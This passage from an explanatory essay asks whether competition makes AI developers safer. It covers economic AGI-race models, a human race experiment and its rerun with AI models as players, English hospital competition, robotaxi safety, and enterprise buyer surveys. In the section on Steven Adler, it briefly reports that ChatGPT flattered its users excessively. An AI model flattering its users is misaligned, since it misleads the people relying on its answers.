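Choi and colleagues also analyze a more general case in which tests are imperfect and models share only some of their flaws. They set a firm's liability equal to its profit and assume that when fear of missing out could lead firms either to release early or to wait, they settle on the better outcome. As the chance of harm rises from 50%, the typical problem changes from racing to waiting too long. Above about 73%, no firm releases early, whether or not it has a rival.

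All of this concerns when a firm releases its AI model. Choi and colleagues leave out how much the firm spends on making it safe. Tsoy's model of competing travel agencies includes spending on safety against ordinary errors, but not against catastrophes.

### Racing for a prize that nobody wants

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide their resources between speed and safety. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while safety spending makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. When the industry's resources are divided among more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

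When enough firms compete, they keep racing even though each expects to lose more from AGI than it gains. Suppose the winner gains 100 if all goes well, but every firm, including those that stayed out, loses 200 in a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 40%, the winner expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20. A firm that lets someone else win expects −80. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would leave them all at zero, but a firm that can't stop the others still does better by trying to win.

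Dziuda says more simply, in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that firms race "because other firms are racing." *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for a race between two players. A disaster that would hurt both equally cancels out when each compares moving now with moving later, so making the disaster worse doesn't make either player more patient. The cancellation is complete only if a player can't make the disaster less likely by holding back, so a company that believed its own restraint would noticeably reduce the danger would have a reason to slow down.

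Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size above which firms expect to lose from AGI rather than profit from it. Giving every firm more computing power always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical size, it also makes AGI safer, because firms can spend more on safety while they improve their models. Above that size, it increases the risk. A government that limited computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with a few firms and reduce it in a crowded one.

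The researchers also think promises can help. If one firm convinces the others that it will spend more on safety and move more slowly, they should slow down too. The researchers suggest this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions of dollars in the technology, since a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to keep up.

The race becomes more dangerous with more rivals in some models but not others. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, has almost the opposite result. In its model, each firm chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, and looser restrictions make the firm more competitive. The risk of catastrophe depends only on the least restricted technology, so a firm that is stricter than its rivals loses ground without making anyone safer. All the firms therefore end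 up with the same restrictions, which depend only on how much the most reckless firm wants to win.

In Polborn's model, slightly loosening safety precautions improves a firm's chance of winning in proportion to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of firms. That fraction is 0.25 for two firms, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five, because a slight advantage is less likely to change who wins when there are more firms. If the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe, firms are therefore most reckless when there are two of them, and additional rivals reduce the danger.

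The difference comes from what each model holds fixed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a given amount of resources among the firms, while Polborn lets each firm choose its restrictions at no direct cost. Both models support the claim that rivalry can lead firms to take risks they would all prefer to avoid, but they don't settle whether an industry with two leading developers is safer than one with six.

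### How large the effect could be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of a race between three developers. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Moving more slowly gives safety research time to catch up, but it also lengthens the period in which dangerous models are in use.

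| Situation | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers choose separately, but arriving early doesn't help them win | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule sets the pace that is best for all three together | 69 months | 6% |

The developers race because competition raises the reduction in risk that each one requires before it will delay another month. Under a common rule, they accept the month if it reduces the accumulated risk by 0.25 percentage points, which just offsets receiving their profits later. A racing developer requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Of this, 0.25 again comes from the delay in profits, 0.5 from each developer counting only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, and 7.5 from the fear of losing the commercial prize to a rival.

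Restraint by one developer helps much less than a rule for all three. If one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the improvement from the common rule. This result is less hopeful than the idea that a cautious company can lead its rivals to follow, but rivals here respond only to their chances of winning and can't lose staff or customers to a company with a better reputation.

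Requiring more safety research also reduces the risk less than one might expect. Gan assumes that each developer devotes 5% of its computing power to safety. Raising that to 25% for everyone would reduce the chance of catastrophe in the race only to about 54%, because developers would respond by putting more of their computing power into capability. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

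These figures aren't estimates of the real danger. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of competition in the model to produce that behaviour. The calculation therefore shows only how much of the danger a common rule could remove if fear of losing the prize made developers race like this, not whether that fear drives real developers.

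The result also weakens under milder assumptions. If the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule reduces it to about 4%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The fear of losing the prize then accounts for less than half of the difference, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes. If the race takes less than about 13 months, no strength of competition makes developers settle on devoting half their computing power to research, so the model can't be calibrated this way.

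The developers in Gan's model, like those in the other race models, also don't face the pressure that Klein and Leffler described. Revenue from customers during the race doesn't affect their choices, so customers can't punish them for a careless release. This simplification is reasonable for a catastrophe that nobody has experienced yet, but it means the model doesn't apply to mistakes that customers notice every day.

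### What people did in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race with small but real payments. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment. Each participant played the part of a company and competed against one other person. In each round, both simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps.

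Unsafe also paid more in each round. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

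A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A loser could not suffer a setback and kept the points from each round.

Under these payoffs, the three groups differed greatly in what two players could expect to earn if both always chose Unsafe. In a race of average length, two players who always chose Safe would expect about 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 61 each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%.

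People still chose Unsafe often in every group. From the second round on, they chose it 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later.

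The clearest other pattern was that players copied their rivals. A player who had just chosen Safe, and who was in an average position in the race, had almost twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. This fits the idea that one company's shortcuts put pressure on the others.

The evidence about players who were behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 27% to 34% higher for each additional step behind. This relationship was barely statistically significant when the researchers controlled for each player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant when they didn't (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a rival who chose Safe, the estimated relationship was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe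 again.

A player's position is also hard to separate from the rival's behaviour. Since Unsafe is worth an extra half step, a player can be one step behind only if the rival has chosen Unsafe two more times than the player has. A player who then switches to Unsafe may fear losing, be annoyed at the rival or expect the rival to keep choosing it. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these patterns as associations and don't claim that one round's choice caused the next.

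The experiment shows that ordinary people will accept a large private risk in a race, and that their choices are more closely related to their rivals' choices than to their own general taste for gambling. It can't show that competition made them less careful, because every participant had a rival. Testing that would require a comparison group that developed the same technology alone, or one that competed for a smaller prize.

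The results are even harder to apply to companies. The participants played for a few pounds over about ten rounds, while a developer has lawyers, investors, employees and a reputation that lasts for years. The game also had no customers who could switch to a safer product, and no victims outside the race. Real developers might therefore be more careful than the participants, because customers can leave, or less careful, because other people bear much of the harm.

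### The same race with AI models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) repeated the race with AI models making the choices. Over the first five rounds of two-player races, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. The seven models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Most of the models used only a few patterns of play, whereas people used all eleven that the researchers identified.

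Being behind affected the models differently. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. But when its instructions described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, it chose Unsafe less often in last place (50%) than in the lead (63%). Without such a description, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position.

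Some of these choices may have little to do with strategy. The researchers also tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the game's state only 22% of the time. When they told it different stories about the same race, its rate of Unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third. The seven larger models may well follow the game better, but a model's choices in this race are poor evidence of what a company's managers would do under competitive pressure.

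## The view that it depends on who can see a failure and who pays for it

The case for competition depends on customers noticing failures and leaving, but most of the race models omit such customers. On a third view, each side is right about different failures. Competition improves the parts of quality where buyers can see failures and those failures lose the seller money. It doesn't improve the rest and can make it worse, because engineers are limited. When a rival fixes a visible fault, a developer may move engineers away from hidden faults to catch up.

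For the travel company's chatbot, this view gives a separate prediction for each failure.

| Failure | Does the travel company notice? | Who bears the loss? | Expected effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misquoting the refund rule | Yes, within days | Travellers at first, then the travel company | Fewer errors |
| Deleting a record once in five million conversations | Rarely, and it may blame its own database | The travel company and its customers | Little improvement, or a decline if engineers move to visible faults |
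| Writing scam messages for a fraudster | Usually not | Strangers | No improvement unless someone makes the developer pay |

Making a developer pay for harm is hard because someone must first trace the harm to its model. The six weeks of tests would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, of which only $50 million would fall on the developer. If a new law required developers to compensate strangers in full, and victims could trace every loss to the model, the tests would be worth the whole $1 billion to the developer. If victims could trace only a tenth of their losses, the tests would be worth $50 million plus a tenth of $950 million, or $145 million. A developer that would lose $200 million by waiting six weeks would run the tests in the first case and skip them in the second.

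### How races to the bottom end

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for a version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They see AI as a tool, like electricity or the internet, that will change society over decades and that people can keep under control. They call races to the bottom "historically extremely common across industries" and list American garment factories, meatpacking, mining, steamboats and early aviation as examples.

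They argue that consumers find it hard to judge how safe a product is, and workers how safe a workplace is, so companies could leave others to bear the cost of accidents. Once regulation makes companies bear that cost, they write, "the race goes away." A regulator can do this by setting standards and inspecting for them, or by holding companies liable for the results. It can also require labels and certificates, which help buyers judge what they are buying.

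Narayanan and Kapoor compare transport with social media to show why some markets reward safety and others don't. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the product failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. When a teenager who spends hours on a video feed becomes depressed, nobody can easily say whether the feed was responsible, and research on the question is inconclusive. TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms. Transport has also had over a century to develop safety standards, and in the car's early decades people didn't consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so they want separate rules for each sector.

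They don't think the developer should always pay. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, so they expect little from training models to refuse. They would rely more on email filters, browser warnings and staff training. If they are right, charging the developer for the scam messages would mostly raise its costs, and the money would do more good if it went to whoever runs the victims' email.

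The essay is mainly about how companies deploy AI in particular products and gives much less weight to races in developing the models themselves. This conflicts with the race models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which the danger arrives with the most capable model. If those economists are right about the danger, rules for chatbots that handle bookings would come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that kind of catastrophe speculative.

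Their argument also leaves open whether improvement requires a disaster. It explains why making companies pay ends a race, but someone still has to pass the law that makes them pay. If legislators act only after enough people have died, an industry may need both a disaster and competition before it becomes safe.

### Why pressure on the average isn't enough

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agrees that competition creates some pressure to fix faults. Adler's *Don't rely on a race to the top* (*Clear-Eyed AI*, April 2025) was written after ChatGPT had begun to flatter its users excessively. Users complained, and OpenAI's chief executive promised some fixes that same day. Anthropic's models had their own problems with trustworthiness, and Adler expected a fix by either company to put pressure on the other.

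As with the refund error, users could see the fault, and the company responded within days. But when Adler tested ChatGPT for flattery the following month, the results were "extremely weird". Complaints can get a company to act quickly without showing whether the repair worked.

Adler's main objection is that making developers safer on the whole differs from ensuring that none of them acts dangerously. Adler calls the second task the adoption problem and thinks it requires every leading developer to follow minimum safety practices. Adler doubts that competition will solve this problem, partly because safety frameworks have spread slowly.

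How much the least careful developer matters depends on who gets hurt. If one developer's model often misquotes refund rules, a travel company can avoid the problem by buying from another. A fraudster, however, will look for the developer whose model is most likely to write scam messages. If nine out of ten developers block such requests, the fraudster uses the tenth, and the victims are little better off than if nobody had blocked them. Competition may even reward the tenth developer with the fraudster's business. The same is true of catastrophes in Polborn's model.

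### English hospitals that competed on price

English hospitals are a test of the conditional view because the government changed what they competed on. The tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) treats patients free of charge. In 1991 the government created an "internal market", in which local health authorities and some family doctors (GPs) bought care from hospitals. The hospitals competed for contracts mainly on price, and the buyers had little information about the quality of treatment.

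Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), in *Competition and Quality*, used data from 1991 to 1999 to compare hospitals that had many rivals within thirty minutes' drive with hospitals that had few. They measured quality by the share of heart-attack patients who died. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it. If competition affected deaths, the gap in death rates between the two groups should have grown at first and shrunk later.

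Hospitals in more competitive areas had higher death rates, and the gap was widest around 1995, when competition was strongest. Over the whole period, the extra deaths associated with competition more than offset the benefit of better medical technology.

The published version, *Competition and quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008), adds that competition reduced waiting times. Buyers could see how long patients waited, but they had no good measure of how well a hospital treated heart attacks. The researchers concluded that hospitals had cut unmeasured quality to shorten waiting times, which is what the conditional view predicts.

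Hospitals may not have got worse overall. People having a heart attack don't shop around, so a hospital could neglect them without losing business while it improved care for patients with planned operations. Propper and colleagues accept that total quality might even have risen. It's also unclear how hard the hospitals were competing. According to a later study by Cooper and colleagues, researchers almost all agree that the internal market never gave hospitals strong financial reasons to change. The best answer to that doubt is that the gap rose and fell with the government's policy, which a permanent difference between city and country hospitals wouldn't have done.

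### English hospitals that competed at fixed prices

From January 2006, NHS patients who needed planned treatment could choose between at least four hospitals. The government paid a fixed price for each treatment, so a hospital could no longer win patients by being cheaper. The government also published waiting times and put information such as death and infection rates on a website.

Few patients have the same operation twice, so they would normally find it hard to punish a bad hospital. But a GP refers many patients and hears how they got on. Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, point out that GPs can therefore act as the repeat customers that Klein and Leffler's argument depends on.

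Two research teams used the reform as a natural experiment. The new rules applied to every hospital but should have mattered more where patients had several hospitals nearby. Both teams therefore used difference-in-differences to test whether deaths fell faster after 2006 in areas with more competition. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, compared hospitals in the financial years 2003/4 and 2007/8 and found that heart-attack deaths fell more at those that had faced more competition at the start.

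Cooper and colleagues instead followed individual patients, using records of 433,325 heart attacks between 2002 and 2008. They measured competition with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI), the sum of the squares of the hospitals' market shares. The HHI is 1 for a market with one hospital, 0.5 for two hospitals with equal shares and 0.25 for four. They took the negative logarithm, −ln(HHI), so that a higher number means more competition, which gives 0, 0.69 and 1.39 for these three markets.

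After the reform, each extra point on this scale went with an additional fall of 0.0014 in the probability of death every quarter. Moving from two equal hospitals to four adds 0.69 points, so over a year the additional fall is

0.0014 × 0.69 × 4 ≈ 0.0039,

or 0.39 percentage points. The average death rate over the whole period was 13.8%, so an extra fall of that size each year would matter a great deal. Before the reform, death rates had fallen at about the same speed in more and less competitive areas, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. This makes it less likely that the competitive areas were simply improving faster all along.

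### The dispute over heart attacks

Politicians soon used these results to argue for more competition, and several public-health researchers objected strongly. In *Bad science concerning NHS competition*, Pollock, Macfarlane and Greener (2012) point out that heart-attack patients don't choose a hospital, since the ambulance takes them to one. They see no way that choosing a hospital for a knee operation could save someone from a heart attack. Fewer than half of the patients in a 2008 survey remembered being offered a choice. Pollock and colleagues attribute the fall in deaths to better prevention and better cardiac treatment, and they accuse the economists of repeating their analysis until an association appeared.

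The economists had already answered an earlier version of these criticisms in *A response to Pollock et al. (2011)*. Bloom, Cooper and colleagues argue there that heart-attack deaths are a good measure of hospital quality because the patients can't choose their hospital. If seriously ill people sought out the best hospitals, those hospitals would have more deaths and look worse than they were. They think competition for planned operations leads to better management, which then benefits every patient. Better management and survival do seem to go together. Cooper and colleagues cite research in which a substantially better-managed hospital (by one standard deviation) had a heart-attack death rate 0.66 percentage points lower.

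Bloom and colleagues also report that hospitals with shorter waits and lower death rates attracted more patients, and from further away, after the reform. They say the cardiac results held after accounting for angioplasty, a procedure that opens blocked arteries. Cooper's team measured competition in thirteen ways and found much the same effect each time, so the finding is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of measure.

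These replies address the claim that competition couldn't have affected deaths from heart attacks, but a later study raised a more serious doubt about whether it did. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, used data up to the financial year 2010/11 and made two changes to the method. They accounted for the type of heart attack, because some types are several times as deadly as others, and they allowed the effect of age and other characteristics to change after 2006. If older patients became more likely to survive for reasons unrelated to competition, and more of them lived near competing hospitals, the earlier estimates could have mistaken that improvement for an effect of competition.

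With both changes, the estimated effect on heart-attack deaths nearly disappeared. The best estimate was a reduction of 0.18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.91 points to an increase of 0.56. There was no clear effect on stroke deaths either. Deaths after hip fractures fell by 0.62 points from an average of 3.5%, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.22. That reduction is large if real, but it is barely statistically significant and is the only clear overall effect among the three conditions.

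Moscelli and colleagues also found that a hospital with few heart-attack deaths didn't necessarily have few deaths from strokes or hip fractures. This counts against the idea that better management improves a whole hospital at once, and so against using heart-attack deaths to judge the rest of a hospital's care.

The evidence on patients who do choose is mixed too. Microeconomic Insights' *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality* describes research on heart-bypass patients, who became more responsive to quality after the reform and whose death rates fell. But Moscelli and colleagues cite studies in which competition slightly increased emergency readmissions after planned hip and knee replacements, and patients reported smaller improvements in their health. On the simplest form of the conditional view, those operations should have had better results, because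 the patients could choose and the price was fixed. One possible explanation is that patients and GPs chose mostly on waiting times and distance, even though they had information about quality.

A commentary from the Health Foundation, a British charity, concludes that competition had at best a marginal benefit, which seems a fair reading of the period after 2006. The stronger evidence for the conditional view is that competition on price went with worse care in the 1990s, while competition at fixed prices seems to have done no comparable harm.

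Differences in funding could explain part of that contrast. Bevan and Skellern (2011), in *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?*, note that NHS funding grew slowly during the internal market, whereas the later reforms came when spending was rising rapidly. A hospital with a growing budget can reduce waiting times without taking staff away from heart-attack patients. The fixed price also has to be high enough to make attracting patients worthwhile. Cooper and colleagues describe an American study in which more competition for patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, was associated with more deaths. Its researchers thought Medicare paid Californian hospitals too little for treating heart attacks. This fits Klein and Leffler's condition, since a hospital that loses money on a patient has no reason to attract another.

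Token prices are not fixed, and the travel company can compare them much more easily than deletion rates. In that respect, it is more like the NHS buyers of the 1990s.

### Self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as a market in which safety helps companies succeed. They describe Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, as cautious about deployment and open about its results. Cruise, owned by General Motors, expanded more aggressively and had worse safety outcomes. Uber's self-driving unit had a "notoriously lax safety culture". By 2025 Waymo was the leader, Cruise was about to shut down and Uber had sold its unit. Tesla, which critics often accuse of testing unfinished technology on its customers, faced lawsuits but was still competing. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety contributed to these differences in success.

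Waymo's safety record is strong. Waymo calculates that, in more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths fell by 95% on the same comparison, to roughly three instead of 58. Quartz (2026), discussing slightly earlier figures, notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and that the data contain few catastrophic crashes.

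Passengers could hardly have learned this from their own rides. Waymo's figures imply about one injury crash every 1.5 million miles, compared with one every 265,000 miles for human drivers. Someone who travels ten miles a week would go about 500 years on average before an injury crash at the human rate, and about 2,800 years at Waymo's. Safety is therefore as hard for a passenger to judge as the chatbot's rare deletions are for the travel company. Passengers can learn about it only from published crash data, the news or a regulator's decision. Many of the possible victims are pedestrians, who never chose the car.

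The order of events matters in judging what punished the less careful companies. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The state then suspended Uber's tests on its roads, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise also had to recall its cars (Lazzaro, 2024, *AI makes self-driving cars possible*). General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024.

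Both companies were still running cars on public roads when their accidents happened. A lax safety culture may already have made investors or partners wary, but Narayanan and Kapoor give no example of customers leaving either company before its accident, and the visible punishment came afterwards. Uber's sale came more than two and a half years after its accident, so other causes, such as the cost of the research, may also have contributed.

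Cruise is the clearer case, but it is better evidence about regulation than about customers. Narayanan and Kapoor describe regulation's role in the industry as "small but helpful", but they also say that Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. Once California had suspended the permits, San Francisco's passengers couldn't choose Cruise's driverless cars even if they still trusted them, so nobody can know how many would have left on their own.

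But the regulator didn't need a new law to act. Self-driving companies already needed permits, so one accident with one victim was enough to take a company off the road. California's response to Cruise therefore didn't depend on a triggering accident, meaning one that changes the rules for everyone. Cruise's rivals could also see what would happen to them after a similar accident, which gave them a reason to be careful before they had one.

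A permit requirement can restrain a company before anyone gets hurt. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several of the cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Passengers had given Waymo little reason to stop, and its injury record was the best argument for continuing, but the regulator could act on a near miss.

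## Whether buyers can detect unreliable AI and pay to avoid it

A robotaxi passenger can't test the car before getting in, but a business can run an AI model on thousands of its own tasks before signing a contract. How much a clean trial proves depends on its length. If a model fails on a share *p* of tasks, and the failures are independent of one another, the chance of seeing none in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is small, this is close to *e*^(−*np*), which drops to 5% once *np* reaches about 3. So a buyer who has seen no failure in *n* tasks can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about

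3/*n*.

After completing 1,000 tasks without a failure, the model could still be failing once in 333 tasks, and after 30,000 it could still be failing once in 10,000. At the latter rate, the travel company, which has 10,000 conversations a day, would see an average of one failure a day.

A buyer who tests two models on 1,000 tasks each often couldn't tell one that fails once in 1,000 tasks from one that fails once in 10,000. On 30,000 tasks each, the first would fail about 30 times and the second about 3, which is enough to tell them apart.

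Checking 30,000 answers at two minutes each takes 1,000 hours. If the checkers miss half of the failures, finding none rules out only failure rates above 6/*n*, where *n* is the number of answers checked. In *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?*, the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz (2026) complains that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all display a notice telling users to check the answers but give them no tools for doing it, such as a way to mark which claims someone has verified.

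A trial also tests the model only as it ran that day. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models that many competing companies host and sell access to. One host might charge 8.8 times as much as another for the same model. On a short set of maths problems, one of Meta's Llama models got between 40% and 75% right, depending on the host. In larger tests of 100 to 150 questions, price had almost no correlation with accuracy (a median of +0.05), but the more expensive hosts were consistently faster.

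Customers can see how fast an answer arrives, but they need a test to find out how often answers are right. Higher prices for speed are therefore what one would expect if the market rewards only visible quality, although speed may also just cost more to supply. Paying more gave only weak protection against inaccuracy. The cheapest host was more than five percentage points less accurate than the best one in 28% of cases, compared with 17% for the most expensive host.

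He and colleagues also found a host whose copy of a model was nearly normal on general knowledge but very bad at multi-step reasoning. When they repeated the tests 13 and 43 days later, prices had hardly moved, but the best choice of host had sometimes changed, occasionally because accuracy had dropped without notice. Buyers who ran such tests could save a lot, since the cheapest adequate host typically cost half as much as the most expensive. But a clean run of 150 questions rules out only failure rates above 2%, so this sort of testing helps detect common faults but can't rule out rare ones.

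### What poor detection does to a developer's incentives

In Klein and Leffler's argument, a developer needs a larger margin to stay honest when customers are less likely to notice skimping. In the earlier example, the required yearly margin rose from about 2.2 to 200 when the chance of detection, *d*, fell from 90% to 1%. A margin of 200 is ten times what the developer would save by skimping, and few customers are worth that much.

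A small travel company would be in this position with the mistaken deletions. If it has 140 conversations a day and the model deletes a record once in five million conversations, the company has about a 1% chance of a deletion in a year. The larger company, with 10,000 conversations a day, has a 52% chance, which lowers the required margin to 3.9. But if it traces only one deletion in ten to the model, *d* falls to about 7% and the margin rises to 28.

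A thousand of the small companies would suffer about ten deletions a year between them. If they told each other about these, they would learn how often deletions happen, which none of them could learn alone, and the developer would have much more to lose. Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers share such information, but a company that has just lost a customer's booking has little reason to publicize it.

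Even a buyer who hears about a rare failure, such as a deleted booking, may not know which other model is more reliable. A rival can win a customer by demonstrating a task that the first model can't do, but it would need fifteen million conversations without a deletion to show that its own rate is below one in five million. The buyer may reasonably decide that chatbots in general shouldn't handle bookings, and give the work back to clerks. In a survey by Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI systems, 74% of data leaders said they would return to processes run by people if AI's error rate exceeded 6%. The question was hypothetical, and a 6% error rate is easier to notice than a rare failure, but the result suggests that buyers often respond to an unreliable model by returning the work to people instead of switching models.

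If one developer's failure causes five developers of equal size to lose equal amounts of business, the one that failed bears a fifth of the loss and its four careful rivals bear the rest. Each developer then has a reason to help its rivals avoid accidents, for instance by sharing safety research, but too little reason to spend money on its own precautions. The problem is smaller for behaviour that a customer can compare in a minute, such as how often a model refuses a harmless request.

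### What enterprise buyers say they want

Most surveys of business buyers come from companies with a stake in the answer. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, has asked companies why they change models. In its 2024 survey, which Willison (2024) quotes, 46% mentioned security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities. The firm surveyed more than 150 technical leaders for *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025). This time performance came first with 61%, followed by price with 36% and security and compliance with 22%, according to heise's *Changing of the guard*.

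The two sets of answers don't show that buyers stopped caring about security within a year. The questions and samples may have differed, and buyers have no reason to switch suppliers over security once every supplier's is acceptable. Neither set separates accuracy from performance in general, so they can't show how much buyers would pay for a lower error rate alone.

More recently, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 senior executives at very large companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. Three quarters of Anthropic's customers in the sample were using its newest models, far more than used its older, cheaper ones. Many of OpenAI's customers had stayed with earlier models that "work well enough". Wang and colleagues also report that where the leading companies' closed models cost more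 overall than open ones, buyers found the extra capability worth the price.

So large companies do pay for quality when they can see it, but they may also need to try a rival product to learn what to look for. In an earlier survey by the same firm, software developers' ratings of Microsoft's Copilot fell by 48 points on a common measure of customer satisfaction after they had tried Cursor, a competing tool, even though Copilot hadn't become worse. This is good evidence that competition helps buyers judge quality, at least for a product they use all day. However, 65% of the executives preferred an established supplier where one was available, for reasons that included trust and simpler purchasing, neither of which requires measuring quality.

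Surveys of switching seem to contradict one another. Dataiku and the Harris Poll surveyed 600 chief information officers and found that 55% had switched models at least once, mainly to cut costs. But heise reports that only 11% of Menlo's respondents had changed supplier in the previous year, while about two thirds had moved to a newer model and 23% had kept the same model. IBM (2026), working with Oxford Economics, surveyed 1,000 executives between February and April 2026, and 71% said it would be difficult to switch their main AI vendor or model.

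The results differ partly because one survey asked about switching at any time and another about switching within a single year. Companies also use several suppliers at once. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 81% were using or testing models from three or more families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. A company with several suppliers can punish one for a bad model by moving some work elsewhere, without the trouble of leaving altogether. Dataiku sells software that makes models easier to swap, and IBM sells advice and systems to companies that want more control. Both benefit when executives worry about depending on one supplier, so their figures on lock-in call for some caution.

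The surveys also suggest that buyers have a limited view of the AI they rely on. In IBM's survey, 91% said they didn't fully understand how their organisation depended on its various AI vendors, models and infrastructure. They had suffered an average of six AI-related disruptions in two years. Dataiku (2026) reports that 85% of the CIOs said problems with tracing or explaining an AI system's results had delayed a project or stopped it from going into use.

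### What buyers do when they can leave easily

Usage records avoid some of the problems with surveys. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models. Most groups of new users left a model quickly, but about 40% of those who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in their fifth month. *State of AI* attributes this to these models being the first to do some valuable job well enough, after which users built their systems around them. Some users of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models left and later came back, perhaps after trying the alternatives. In programming, even a modest change in quality or speed could lead customers to switch models from one week to the next.

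OpenRouter is close to the market that the optimists describe, but most of the spending happens elsewhere. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that OpenRouter's customers are the most sensitive to price and capability, because they chose a service that lets them switch models. Large enterprises with negotiated contracts are absent, and those that have already tested a model in their own systems probably switch more slowly.

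### When a less accurate model is the better buy

Some American companies use Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to customise. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied a lot on Alibaba's Qwen models. Some American politicians regard such models as a security risk. If they are right, much of that risk falls on others, so the companies have little reason to consider it when they compare prices.

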